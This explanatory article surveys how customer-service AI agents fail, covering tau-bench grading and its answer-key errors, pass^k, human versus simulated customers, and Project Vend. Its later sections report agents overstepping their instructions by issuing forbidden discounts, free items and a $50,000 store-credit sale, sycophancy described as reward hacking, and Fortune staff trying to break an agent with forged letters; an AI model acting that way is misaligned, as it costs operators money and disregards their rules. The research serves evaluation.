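# How autonomous AI agents fail with unpredictable customers

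## What a customer-facing agent does and what makes customers unpredictable

A customer-facing AI agent is a program that talks to a company's customers and acts on their requests. It uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The company connects the model to software that lets it look up orders, issue refunds or cancel bookings, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. The term "agent" has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

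These agents do best with a customer who asks for one clear thing, supplies the details and accepts the answer. But many customers haggle, forget the order number, change their minds halfway through or misremember how they paid.

The support agent of Airbnb, the home-rental platform, can already cancel a reservation or change its dates inside the chat, according to the earnings call quoted in CXM's *Airbnb’s AI Speeds Customer Service, Boosts Profits, Plans for Real World Impact*. After first launching the agent in the United States, Airbnb credited it with a 15% drop in people's need to contact a human agent. By November 2026, analysts at the investment bank Raymond James estimated that Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of support issues without a person, according to Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported after interviewing the company's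 finance chief that satisfaction scores had also improved. None of these numbers measures how often the agent made the right decision.

Andon Labs lets agents run real businesses to see what happens. It started with a vending machine in Anthropic's office, an experiment called Project Vend, and has since put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers. Other agents under it handle purchasing and customer messages. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the San Francisco shop's staff.

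### One refund request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a test in which a second language model plays the customer. It includes a small online shop with invented orders. One customer, Mei Davis, has received an order and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions.

Before the customer writes anything, the model receives text from the operator, the business that deploys the agent (here, the shop). This text contains the policy, which is the operator's written rules on what the agent may do for customers. The model also receives a list of tools it can use. The customer's first message is added to the text. The model then uses the rules and the conversation to produce one next step, which is either a reply to her or a tool call. A tool call is a request to a program that reads or changes something, such as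 an order record.

The model's first useful call here only reads data. It sends the order number, and the program returns the items, their options and their prices. This result is also added to the text, and the model reads everything again. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, not both, so a good agent explains this and tells her that returning the bottle would refund $54.04, while the exchange would save her $41.64. She picks the return. The agent repeats the details and waits for her to confirm before making the call that changes the order, which needs the order number, the item number and the payment method that will receive the refund. The order's status changes to "return requested", and the agent tells her so.

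The model retains nothing from one step of the cycle to the next, so everything it needs must be in the text it reads at each step. The context window limits how much text it can take into account at once, and a long policy, a long conversation and bulky order records must all fit within it. To manage this, engineers build a scaffold around the model, consisting of the instructions, tools, memory and checks that turn it into an agent.

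The checks catch only violations of rules that the engineers turned into code. In the test by Yao and colleagues, an attempt to send a refund to a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile fails with an error message. But their simulated airline leaves the baggage rules to the model. The free allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, and the agent fills in how many bags the passenger must pay for. If it misreads the rule, the booking program accepts the wrong number.

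Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models, had Claude classify them, and found that 73% seemed to have a human in the loop (a person who must or can intervene) and that only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. These averages reflect software engineering, which made up nearly half of the calls, far more than customer service, which made up at most a few percent. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which some service agents do all day. Agents that sort incoming service requests also scored above 6 on its ten-point scale of autonomy.

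The model playing Mei Davis has been given instructions that the agent can't see: she is in debt, she is sad today, she keeps her messages very short, and if she can have only one of the two things she asks for, she wants whichever saves more. The agent gets this information only if she types it. She can't see the agent's tool calls either.

Yao and colleagues describe this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the full situation. The state of the world consists of the database and the customer. The agent sees neither directly, so it learns about the database by calling tools and about the customer by exchanging messages. The same call on the same database records always gives the same result, but the customer's replies are partly random, so the same message from the agent can get a different answer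 each time. A customer is unpredictable in this sense if the agent cannot work out her next message from what it knows, even if she does nothing unusual.

Customers' messages are also an unreliable guide to what they want. In an airline example from the same test, a passenger asks to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The policy doesn't allow the agent to change a basic economy ticket, but the passenger bought it 21 hours ago and can still cancel within 24. The agent explains this and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new flight. The passenger's hidden instructions are to cancel and rebook if a change isn't possible, but the passenger replies only that the agent should cancel. If the agent takes this literally and ends the conversation, the passenger is left without a flight.

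### The operator is absent and the customer is talking

An agent answers to the operator, who sets its goals and rules, and to the customer it serves. The customer can ask for things but may not make rules on the operator's behalf, so a shopper who writes that refunds are now unlimited doesn't change the refund policy. Anthropic draws much the same distinction in its constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave, which discusses how to be helpful to Anthropic, to the operators who build on its models, and to end users.

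The operator and the customer usually want the same thing. The shop, for example, is happy for Mei Davis to return her bottle. Their interests conflict over discounts, exceptions and deadlines, and there the customer has an advantage, whether or not she is right, because she is present. She can explain, plead, repeat herself and answer back, and every message she sends is about her particular case. The operator wrote general rules, perhaps months ago, and is not in the conversation to say what it meant by them. A shop assistant could ask the manager, but an agent can ask the operator only if the scaffold includes a way to do so.

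Written rules also don't cover every request. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes an example from the constitution in which an operator has set Claude up to support one software product and a user asks a general coding question. Claude can typically help, since it interprets its job broadly unless told otherwise. That seems right for a coding question, which costs the operator almost nothing to answer, but being equally generous with refunds costs the operator money.

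### Six kinds of unpredictable behaviour

Two research teams have catalogued difficult customers. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) used marketing research and logs of real conversations with language models to identify four types: customers who request unavailable services, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to search for customer behaviors that make a given agent fail even though the task is still solvable.

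Neither catalogue has a place for haggling or for lies. A fuller list, sorted by what the customer does, has six entries:

- An unusual request is one that the tools or the policy don't provide for. A passenger wants a window seat, and the booking tool has no field for seats.
- Missing information leaves the agent to guess or ask. The whole message is "Book train, 2".
- With a contradiction or change of mind, a later message undoes an earlier one. A shopper asks for a different laptop, then says not to submit that yet because the address has to change too.
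- Bargaining is an attempt to get better terms than those on offer, as when a shopper will take two chairs if the shop knocks a fifth off the price.
- A false claim is any untrue statement the agent might act on, whether or not the customer knows it is untrue. A customer asks for the money back on her credit card, having paid with a gift card.
- Playful testing means asking for something mainly to see what the agent will do. A journalist asks a purchasing agent for edible insects.

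The window seat and clipped message examples come from Shim and colleagues, and the laptop and gift card examples come from Xie and colleagues. The insect example comes from a trial in which about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. They also asked it for firearms and marijuana, and one told it to shut down and hand control back to a human. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused all of these requests.

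Impatience and small talk are not on the list because they are ways of talking that can accompany any of the six. Shim and colleagues modeled impatience by programming simulated customers to get angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it still hasn't finished although it has everything it needs. The chance of an outburst rises with each such event, and after the first outburst the customer stays cynical to the end. The model is based on research into how real customers react to poor service, and it means that agents cause some of the unpredictability they face.

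Most of this behaviour is ordinary and honest. People don't memorise order numbers, so they write "the blue one" or "same as before". Xie and colleagues list ten behaviours that exposed weaknesses in agents, all of which would be familiar to anyone who has worked at a counter. Customers mention a second request only after the agent has started on the first, or raise a condition just as it is about to act. They want to go one small step at a time, or they ask for a human. They don't correct the agent's wrong guess because they didn't notice it or didn't think correcting it was their job. In one part of the study, the instructions for judging simulated customers used the standard of a "reasonable but difficult requester".

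This shows that an agent can fail without anyone lying to it. It doesn't show that liars are rare, because the search excluded simulated customers who made up facts. The clearest dishonesty in these examples is a letter that one Fortune editor forged on hotel letterhead, mentioning senior colleagues by name to make a request look official. Vendo also refused that request. The customer with the gift card had forgotten how she paid, and said a gift card was fine once the agent told her.

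### What counts as a failure

A failure is an avoidable decision by the agent that harms the customer, the operator or a third party. An unhappy customer or an unfinished task doesn't by itself count as a failure.

An "avoidable" failure is hard to define, but Xie and colleagues have a workable test. They had people read 150 failed conversations, three fifths of them about phone, banking or delivery services and the rest about maths and coding tasks. To blame the agent, a reader had to identify the turn where it went wrong, the rule that applied and something better it could have done at that point. Readers identified all three in 143 of the conversations.

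The laptop order is one such case. The customer wanted a different version of the laptop, sent to a New York address already saved in the profile. The customer made the two requests piecemeal, but had stated both before the agent acted, and approved the agent's summary. The agent then said that a pending order allows only one modification and asked the customer to choose. The customer chose the address, and the agent never changed the laptop. The limit applied to item changes, not to the address. When a simulated customer stated everything sooner, the agent made both changes under the same rules and with the same tools, so the refusal was avoidable.

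Some tasks are impossible. If the booking tool can't reserve a window seat, the agent is right to decline, however annoyed the passenger gets. It would fail if it told the passenger that the seat was reserved.

Customers can also get poor service because of a company's bad policies. An airline may sell tickets that passengers can't change, and an agent that politely refuses to change one has done its job. Small (2026), in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, puts much of the blame for poor service on the companies: if a company puts saving money ahead of helping customers, its chatbot will too. Small also cites a survey by the research firm Qualtrics in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, four times the rate for AI use in general. That figure isn't an error rate for agents, because it combines their mistakes with stingy rules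 they followed correctly. A rough way to separate the two is to imagine a careful employee with the same rules, tools and messages. If the employee would have done the same thing, the fault lies with whoever wrote the rules or built the tools.

An agent's mistakes can harm people outside the conversation. An agent that cancels the wrong Airbnb reservation hurts a host who never wrote to it. A mistake can also happen to do no harm. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in their test can issue a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still get full marks because the final records are correct. The customer in that case wanted the return, but another might have said no if asked.

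An agent can also fail when no customer is being difficult. During the Fortune trial, Vendo received dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

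## How often agents fail, and how well tests predict it

On *τ-bench*, the source of the Mei Davis example, the best agents tested up to mid-2026 fail about one airline task in six. That figure excludes tasks with known errors and comes from tests in which a language model plays the customer. Agents usually do worse when people play the customer. In one comparison, an agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of conversations with simulated customers and 63.6% of those with people.

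### How τ-bench grades an agent

Yao and colleagues invented a shop with 1,000 orders and an airline with 2,000 reservations, and wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. Each task has instructions for the simulated customer and a hidden answer key listing the changes a correct agent would make to the database.

A run lasts until the simulated customer ends the conversation or the agent has taken 30 actions. A program then compares the database with the one the answer key would produce. For Mei Davis, the only change allowed is the return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card. The program also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed, which for Davis is how much each option would save her. The agent passes if both the database and the messages match the answer key, and otherwise scores zero.

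Nobody has to read the conversations, so researchers can run the test as often as their budget allows. But the test works only if every task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions don't specify how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose a different card on each run, and the agent can fail even if it makes no mistakes. To catch such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with one model and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved.

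The first results, from 2024, are now out of date. GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 20.0% and 10.8%. The researchers examined 36 failed shop conversations in which they judged GPT-4o to be at fault. In just over half, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer incomplete or false information. In a quarter, it made the wrong kind of change, usually because it overlooked a rule. In the rest, it dealt with only part of the request.

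Deleting the written policy lowered GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that it was handling most of them by common sense and getting little from the rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

### The same average can hide different risks

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same requests every time or occasionally fails any request. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits code because a tester can discard failed attempts, but a customer gets only one conversation, during which the agent may wrongly cancel her flight.

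Nobody knows an agent's true success rate on a task, so researchers run the task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is then:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. Those ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 28 contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average. The formula doesn't have this bias, but it needs at least k runs and becomes very rough when k is close to n. For the same ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2%, whereas nine successes instead of eight would have made it 20%.

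Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can have different pass^8 scores. The first agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and has an 80% chance on the other half. It has about a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row on one of the harder tasks, so its pass^8 is the average of 100% and 17%, or about 58%.

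The first agent has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request, so the operator can't make it safer by keeping certain requests away from it. If it fails, a second try will probably work, assuming the first did no lasting damage.

With the second agent, half of the customers run no risk of a mistake and the other half run a risk of one in five. The customers at risk are worse off than with the first agent, even though the second has the better pass^8. But the operator can find the risky requests by testing and give them to an employee. Both agents make the same number of mistakes overall, so if eight customers arrive with requests picked at random, the chance that all eight get the right result is 43% with either agent.

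Real agents look more like the second. GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its average success rate of 61.2% would have given a pass^8 of only 2%. So it got some tasks right nearly every time.

### Errors in the answer keys

Some of the failures came from errors in the test. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, reviewed every task by hand and found answer keys that broke the test's own policy. The airline's rules allow the agent to compensate a passenger for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation. In one task the passenger wanted neither, yet the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the rules scored zero. One answer key for the shop required exchanging an item for the identical item, which the shop forbids. Other keys accepted only one of several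 permitted outcomes, such as a booking with no checked bags when three free bags would have been equally correct.

The audit also found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks gave the simulated customer incomplete instructions. In a typical case, the instructions said to pay with "the credit card" when the customer had two on file, and the answer key accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that these problems capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. The errors carried over into τ²-bench, a 2025 successor, because it reused both sets of tasks.

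They corrected the keys, filled in the instructions and ran three models on both versions, averaging over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 came last of the three models on the original airline tasks but first on the corrected ones, by almost seven points. Anyone who chose a model by the old airline scores could have chosen the wrong one. Only part of the rise comes from better answer keys, because the simulated customers also had fuller instructions. Real customers can be vague, such as when they say "the credit card" but have two.

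The scoring also has an error that favors agents. Sometimes the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that ends the conversation immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. Its airline score is higher than any model's in the 2024 results. Because it passes the same tasks every time, its airline pass^k is 38% for every k.

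Old airline scores are therefore nearly useless as failure rates, because they are too low for good agents and too high for agents that do very little. Both problems are much smaller in old shop scores.

### Scores in 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the Amazon audit to identify 24 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed, and dropped them instead of repairing them. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the remaining 26 tasks.

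The Princeton University group publishes the results on a public leaderboard. The highest score is 58.8% on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which has all 50 tasks, and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which has only 26. Each task in the clean version is worth almost four points, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

An agent's failure rate depends on who writes its instructions and tools as well as on the model. *τ^τ-bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can build a customer-service agent from a company's records. The researchers first changed every value in the airline and shop policies, such as fees and deadlines, because models may have memorised the public versions. An expert who knew the rules, working with a model's help, built agents that passed 82.3% of the airline conversations and 84.0% of the shop conversations on a limited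 budget for running costs. The best AI builder's agents passed fewer, 55.9% and 72.8%, largely because the builder had missed some of the rules.

Consistency has improved less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by taking the success rate p on each task, computing (2p − 1)² and averaging over the tasks. A task counts as 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and as 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The most accurate agent on the clean airline tasks scores 0.77. Another agent is right almost as often, 78.5% of the time, but scores only 0.50, so its customers' results depend much more on luck. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. One gets 0.69 while passing only 32.1% of runs, because it mostly fails the same tasks each time. The flawed tasks don't explain the inconsistency, since removing them didn't reliably reduce it.

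It would help if agents could tell when they had got something wrong. After every task, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was. When each of the most accurate airline agent's successful conversations was paired with each of its failed ones, the agent had given the successful one a higher rating in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also had a language model check the conversations for broken rules. The most common violation for every model tested was a wrong charge or refund.

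Rabanser and colleagues argue that people who review an agent's work may still find it useful if it gets one task in ten wrong and they can't predict which. They consider the same agent unacceptable where its output takes effect directly, as with customer-service chatbots.

### People in the customer's place

All of these scores come from one language model talking to another. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read the instructions for a τ-bench customer, played that customer in a chat window, and then filled in a survey. Three participants did each of the 165 tasks. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

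The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It scored higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks, including their errors. This lowers both figures, but the comparison is still fair because people and models faced the same tasks. If the ceilings from the Amazon audit are right, a rule-following agent could score at most about 85% across all 165 tasks. The agent fell about 7 points short of that with the easiest simulated customer and more than 20 points short with people.

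The clearest difference between human customers and those played by GPT-4o is how much they say at once. Of the messages people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent couldn't find the account. The participant then tried a user name, and later wasn't sure which order it was when the agent asked. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

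Simulated customers are also nicer. GPT-4o used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In an airline task where the agent had the wrong booking, the human participant wrote only "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing which reservation was right, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said didn't match the trip.

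People also wrote things like "This is ridiculous", which the simulated customers rarely did. The evidence on anger is weaker than the rest because Zhou and colleagues counted such phrases across whole conversations without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

In a test by Zhou and colleagues on 50 tasks, telling a simulated customer to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall. They instructed GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, to reveal information gradually, push back and get frustrated after errors. It became less polite, though still more polite than people, and expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its score for overall resemblance to human customers, where 100 is a perfect match, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. People compared with other people score 92.7.

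In the survey, participants also often disagreed with the program's grades. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, they judged 70.6% successful. Of those that it marked as passes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either can be wrong. The program can reject a good outcome because the answer key is wrong or too narrow. A customer can't see the database and may not know the policy, so she might be happy with a refund that the agent should not have given.

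### When a simulated customer makes the agent look worse

Tests with simulated customers don't always overstate how well an agent performs. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied an agent based on GPT-4o on 18 shop tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran candidates five times each with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in four tasks each. The Americans were split into groups by age and dialect, and most groups in the study had about 40 people.

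The agent's success rate averaged 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with the American participants. These averages were close only because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. When tasks were grouped by simulated success rate, the human and simulated results differed by about 15 percentage points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

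Part of the first gap probably arises because the researchers chose the tasks based on only five runs of each. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it will still fail five times in a row about one time in six, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have gone better in a sixth simulated run too. Chance doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39% as easily, because chance alone should bring results closer to the average of 50%, and these fell well below it.

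A model that plays the customer badly can also make the agent do worse. Zhou and colleagues included four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate users or people, and the agent did worse with all four than it did with people. These models were among the less humanlike simulated customers in the study. Zhou and colleagues think they couldn't follow the instructions for the part, and one of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

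An agent's score depends on which model plays the customer, even among capable models. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 shop tasks with four different models as the customer. The agent passed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a company tested two agents with different simulated customers, it could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference between the agents.

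The averages also hide differences between groups. The agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The overall gap remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because all the American participants belonged to one of these two groups, the study can't separate the effects of race and dialect. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

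### Who caused the failure

A task can fail without the agent failing, which here means making an avoidable decision that does harm. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and the agent alone in 24.5%. With simulated customers, they blamed the customer in 40.0% and the agent in 48.9%.

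These shares are uncertain. When Yao and colleagues similarly reviewed 50 failed airline conversations, they blamed the simulated customer in only 2%. The tasks were different, but a gap between 2% and 40% suggests that the two teams also used different criteria for assigning blame. For example, a reviewer could blame the customer for forgetting to mention a second item, or the agent for not asking whether there was anything else.

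The participants in both studies role-played customers from a written brief, and some mistakes probably happened because they misread or forgot it. A real customer knows what she wants, even if she explains it badly. The orders were also invented, so no participant was arguing over their own money.

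## Giving in to customers at the operator's expense

An agent gives in when it grants a request it has good reason to refuse, even though the customer has told it nothing false. The reason may be a written rule or simply what the request would cost the operator. For example, a shopper might ask for money off, and the agent creates a discount code even though the shop doesn't offer discounts. It would be a different mistake to believe a shopper who falsely claimed to be a student, or to misread the policy as giving everyone 10% off. Accurate information would prevent those two mistakes, but an agent that gives in already has the information it needs.

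Correcting an agent that gives in too easily can cause the opposite error, where it refuses an exception that the policy allows. For example, the airline passenger with the basic economy ticket couldn't change it but had bought it recently enough to cancel. If the airline discovers that its agent changes such tickets whenever passengers plead, it could add an instruction to hold firm on basic economy. That would stop the improper changes, but the agent may then turn this passenger away too, because he has the same kind of ticket and makes the same request as the people it should refuse. His case differs only in when he bought the ticket, and the new instruction gives the agent no reason to check that.

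### Project Vend in spring 2025

In March and April 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic. Willison's blog post *Project Vend* quotes part of the agent's instructions, which made it the owner of the business, told it to generate profits, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

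Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs staff also restocked the fridge. Claudius kept notes on things like its cash balance, because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window.

Customers soon talked Claudius into handing out discount codes. Other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave away some items for free, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

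An employee asked for a metal cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius began selling what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

One employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

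### More profit and more refunds

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a much healthier business. Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop under the name Claudius. Neither model had special training as a shopkeeper. Anthropic rewrote the instructions and added fixed procedures, an AI manager, and new tools. The tools included customer records, a web browser, and an inventory list that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could also send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered their goods.

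Loss-making weeks became rare. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and even some kinds of tungsten cube sold at a profit. Anthropic found Claudius far better at dealing with customers who bargained in good faith.

The shop's AI agent remained an easy target for some people. After the AI manager was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount usually costs a shop part of its margin, while a refund costs it the whole sale, so these changes may have cost more than they saved. This is uncertain because the counts leave out the amounts of money involved, and some refunds may have been justified. Employees also tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price, and newspaper reporters who later tested the system found ways to get things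 free.

### $50,000 of store credit for $1,000

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. According to the company's *Safety Report* (2025), more than 500 people had used them and sales had passed $14,000. The company had tried six models, and no agent had made a meaningful profit. Some agents gave discounts even though their instructions explicitly forbade it.

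The costliest example began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" during which everything cost $1, including special orders that the shop would first have to buy. A customer, whom the report calls Mark, saw nothing he wanted in stock and asked whether he could buy credit to use later. He didn't suggest any terms, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

A shop that sells credit is borrowing from its customers, because it takes money now and owes goods later. At $1 for each $50 credit, the shop would have owed $50 in goods for every dollar it borrowed. A second customer, Ben, asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. When Ben pointed out that 1,000 credits of $50 each come to $50,000, the agent apologised and accepted his figure. It then let him use some of the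 new credit to pay for the credit itself.

| Stage | Cash the shop receives | Credit it owes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credit, as offered to Mark | $1 | $50 | −$49 |
| Ben's order, as the agent first understood it | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Ben's order after he corrected the sum | $1,000 | $50,000 | −$49,000 |
| After Ben paid with his new credit | $0 | $49,000 | −$49,000 |

Ben also spent $13 of the credit on Happy Hour goods, which left him with $48,987. Paying with credit didn't increase the shop's loss on paper, but it removed the only cash in the deal. The agent had justified the sale by saying the shop needed that cash to fill its orders.

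The shop's cost would have depended on what Ben bought. At normal prices, the goods would have cost the shop somewhat less than $48,987, because part of each price is profit. At Happy Hour prices, he could have bought almost 49,000 items of any kind.

The agent should have stopped well before that. It had no reason to sell special orders for $1 without knowing what they would cost. When Mark asked for credit, it could have sold him $1 of credit for $1, since he had asked for nothing better. When Ben wanted a thousand times as much, it should have noticed that the offer had no limit. After his correction, it wrote out the whole bargain, $50,000 for $1,000, and asked Ben, who stood to gain, whether it should create the order. It could have asked Andon Labs instead. It had one more chance to stop when Ben proposed to pay with the shop's own credit.

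Ben deceived nobody, since his arithmetic was correct and the agent had set the terms itself. But he flattered it, saying he wanted to show his appreciation and help the business grow. At a customer's request, the agent was also starting its messages with scores for the customer's trust and business, and it gave Ben ten out of ten for both throughout. Andon Labs notes that it seemed to prioritize these scores over profit.

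During the same Happy Hour, a customer called Adam asked if a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup truck, was on the menu. The agent sold him one for $1, in a $14 order that also included three tungsten cubes. After someone questioned whether the shop could afford the orders, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert. It estimated that the Happy Hour orders would cost $493,345 to fill, against $40 of revenue, yet it still counted Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. It eventually cancelled orders made during the Happy Hour. The agent couldn't have bought the truck by itself anyway, because a person has to make the final purchase.

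### The argument that helpfulness training is to blame

Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in because of how companies train chatbots. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers train a model partly on people's ratings of its replies.
2. People often rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them.
3. The model therefore learns to please the person it is talking to, even when a less pleasing reply would be better.
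4. It goes on doing this when it acts through tools, and when it is supposed to serve the operator's interests as well as the customer's.

If all four are true, an agent will tend to give customers discounts that the operator wouldn't want it to give.

The training method in the first premise is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score well with the second model. All the major developers have used some version of this method. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 survey, describes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

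There is decent evidence that raters reward agreement and that models learn from it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in assistants from several model families and traced it partly to ratings that favored agreeable replies. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, in April 2025 because the model had become excessively sycophantic. The users were the same before and after the update, so the change must have come from the model.

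It is less certain that sycophancy in conversation carries over to an agent's actions. In an ordinary chat, the person typing is usually the person the model should serve, so training gives the model little practice at telling the two apart. In a shop, pleasing the customer can hurt the operator. Most research on sycophancy is about behavior that harms the user, such as endorsing a user's false belief. It is a reasonable guess that the same habit makes an agent create a discount code, but Anthropic itself presents this explanation as speculation.

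### Other explanations for the losses

Missing cost information explains the losses on metal cubes at least as well. Claudius hadn't looked up what the cubes cost, so it may have had no sign that it was selling at a loss. Once it could see its costs and had to research prices before quoting them, it became much better at keeping a profit margin. But missing cost information doesn't explain why it gave a tungsten cube away, which brings in no money whatever the cube costs. Ben's agent had both figures in its own message, so better tools would not have given it any new information.

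Claudius may have gone back to discounts because of a weak memory, with the plan to abolish them dropping out of its context window. But an agent that agrees with whoever spoke last would have done the same, siding first with the employee who criticised discounts and then with the next one who wanted a code. Checking whether the plan was still in the context window when Claudius issued the next code would distinguish the two explanations. Memory is an unlikely cause of the credit sale, which took only a few messages.

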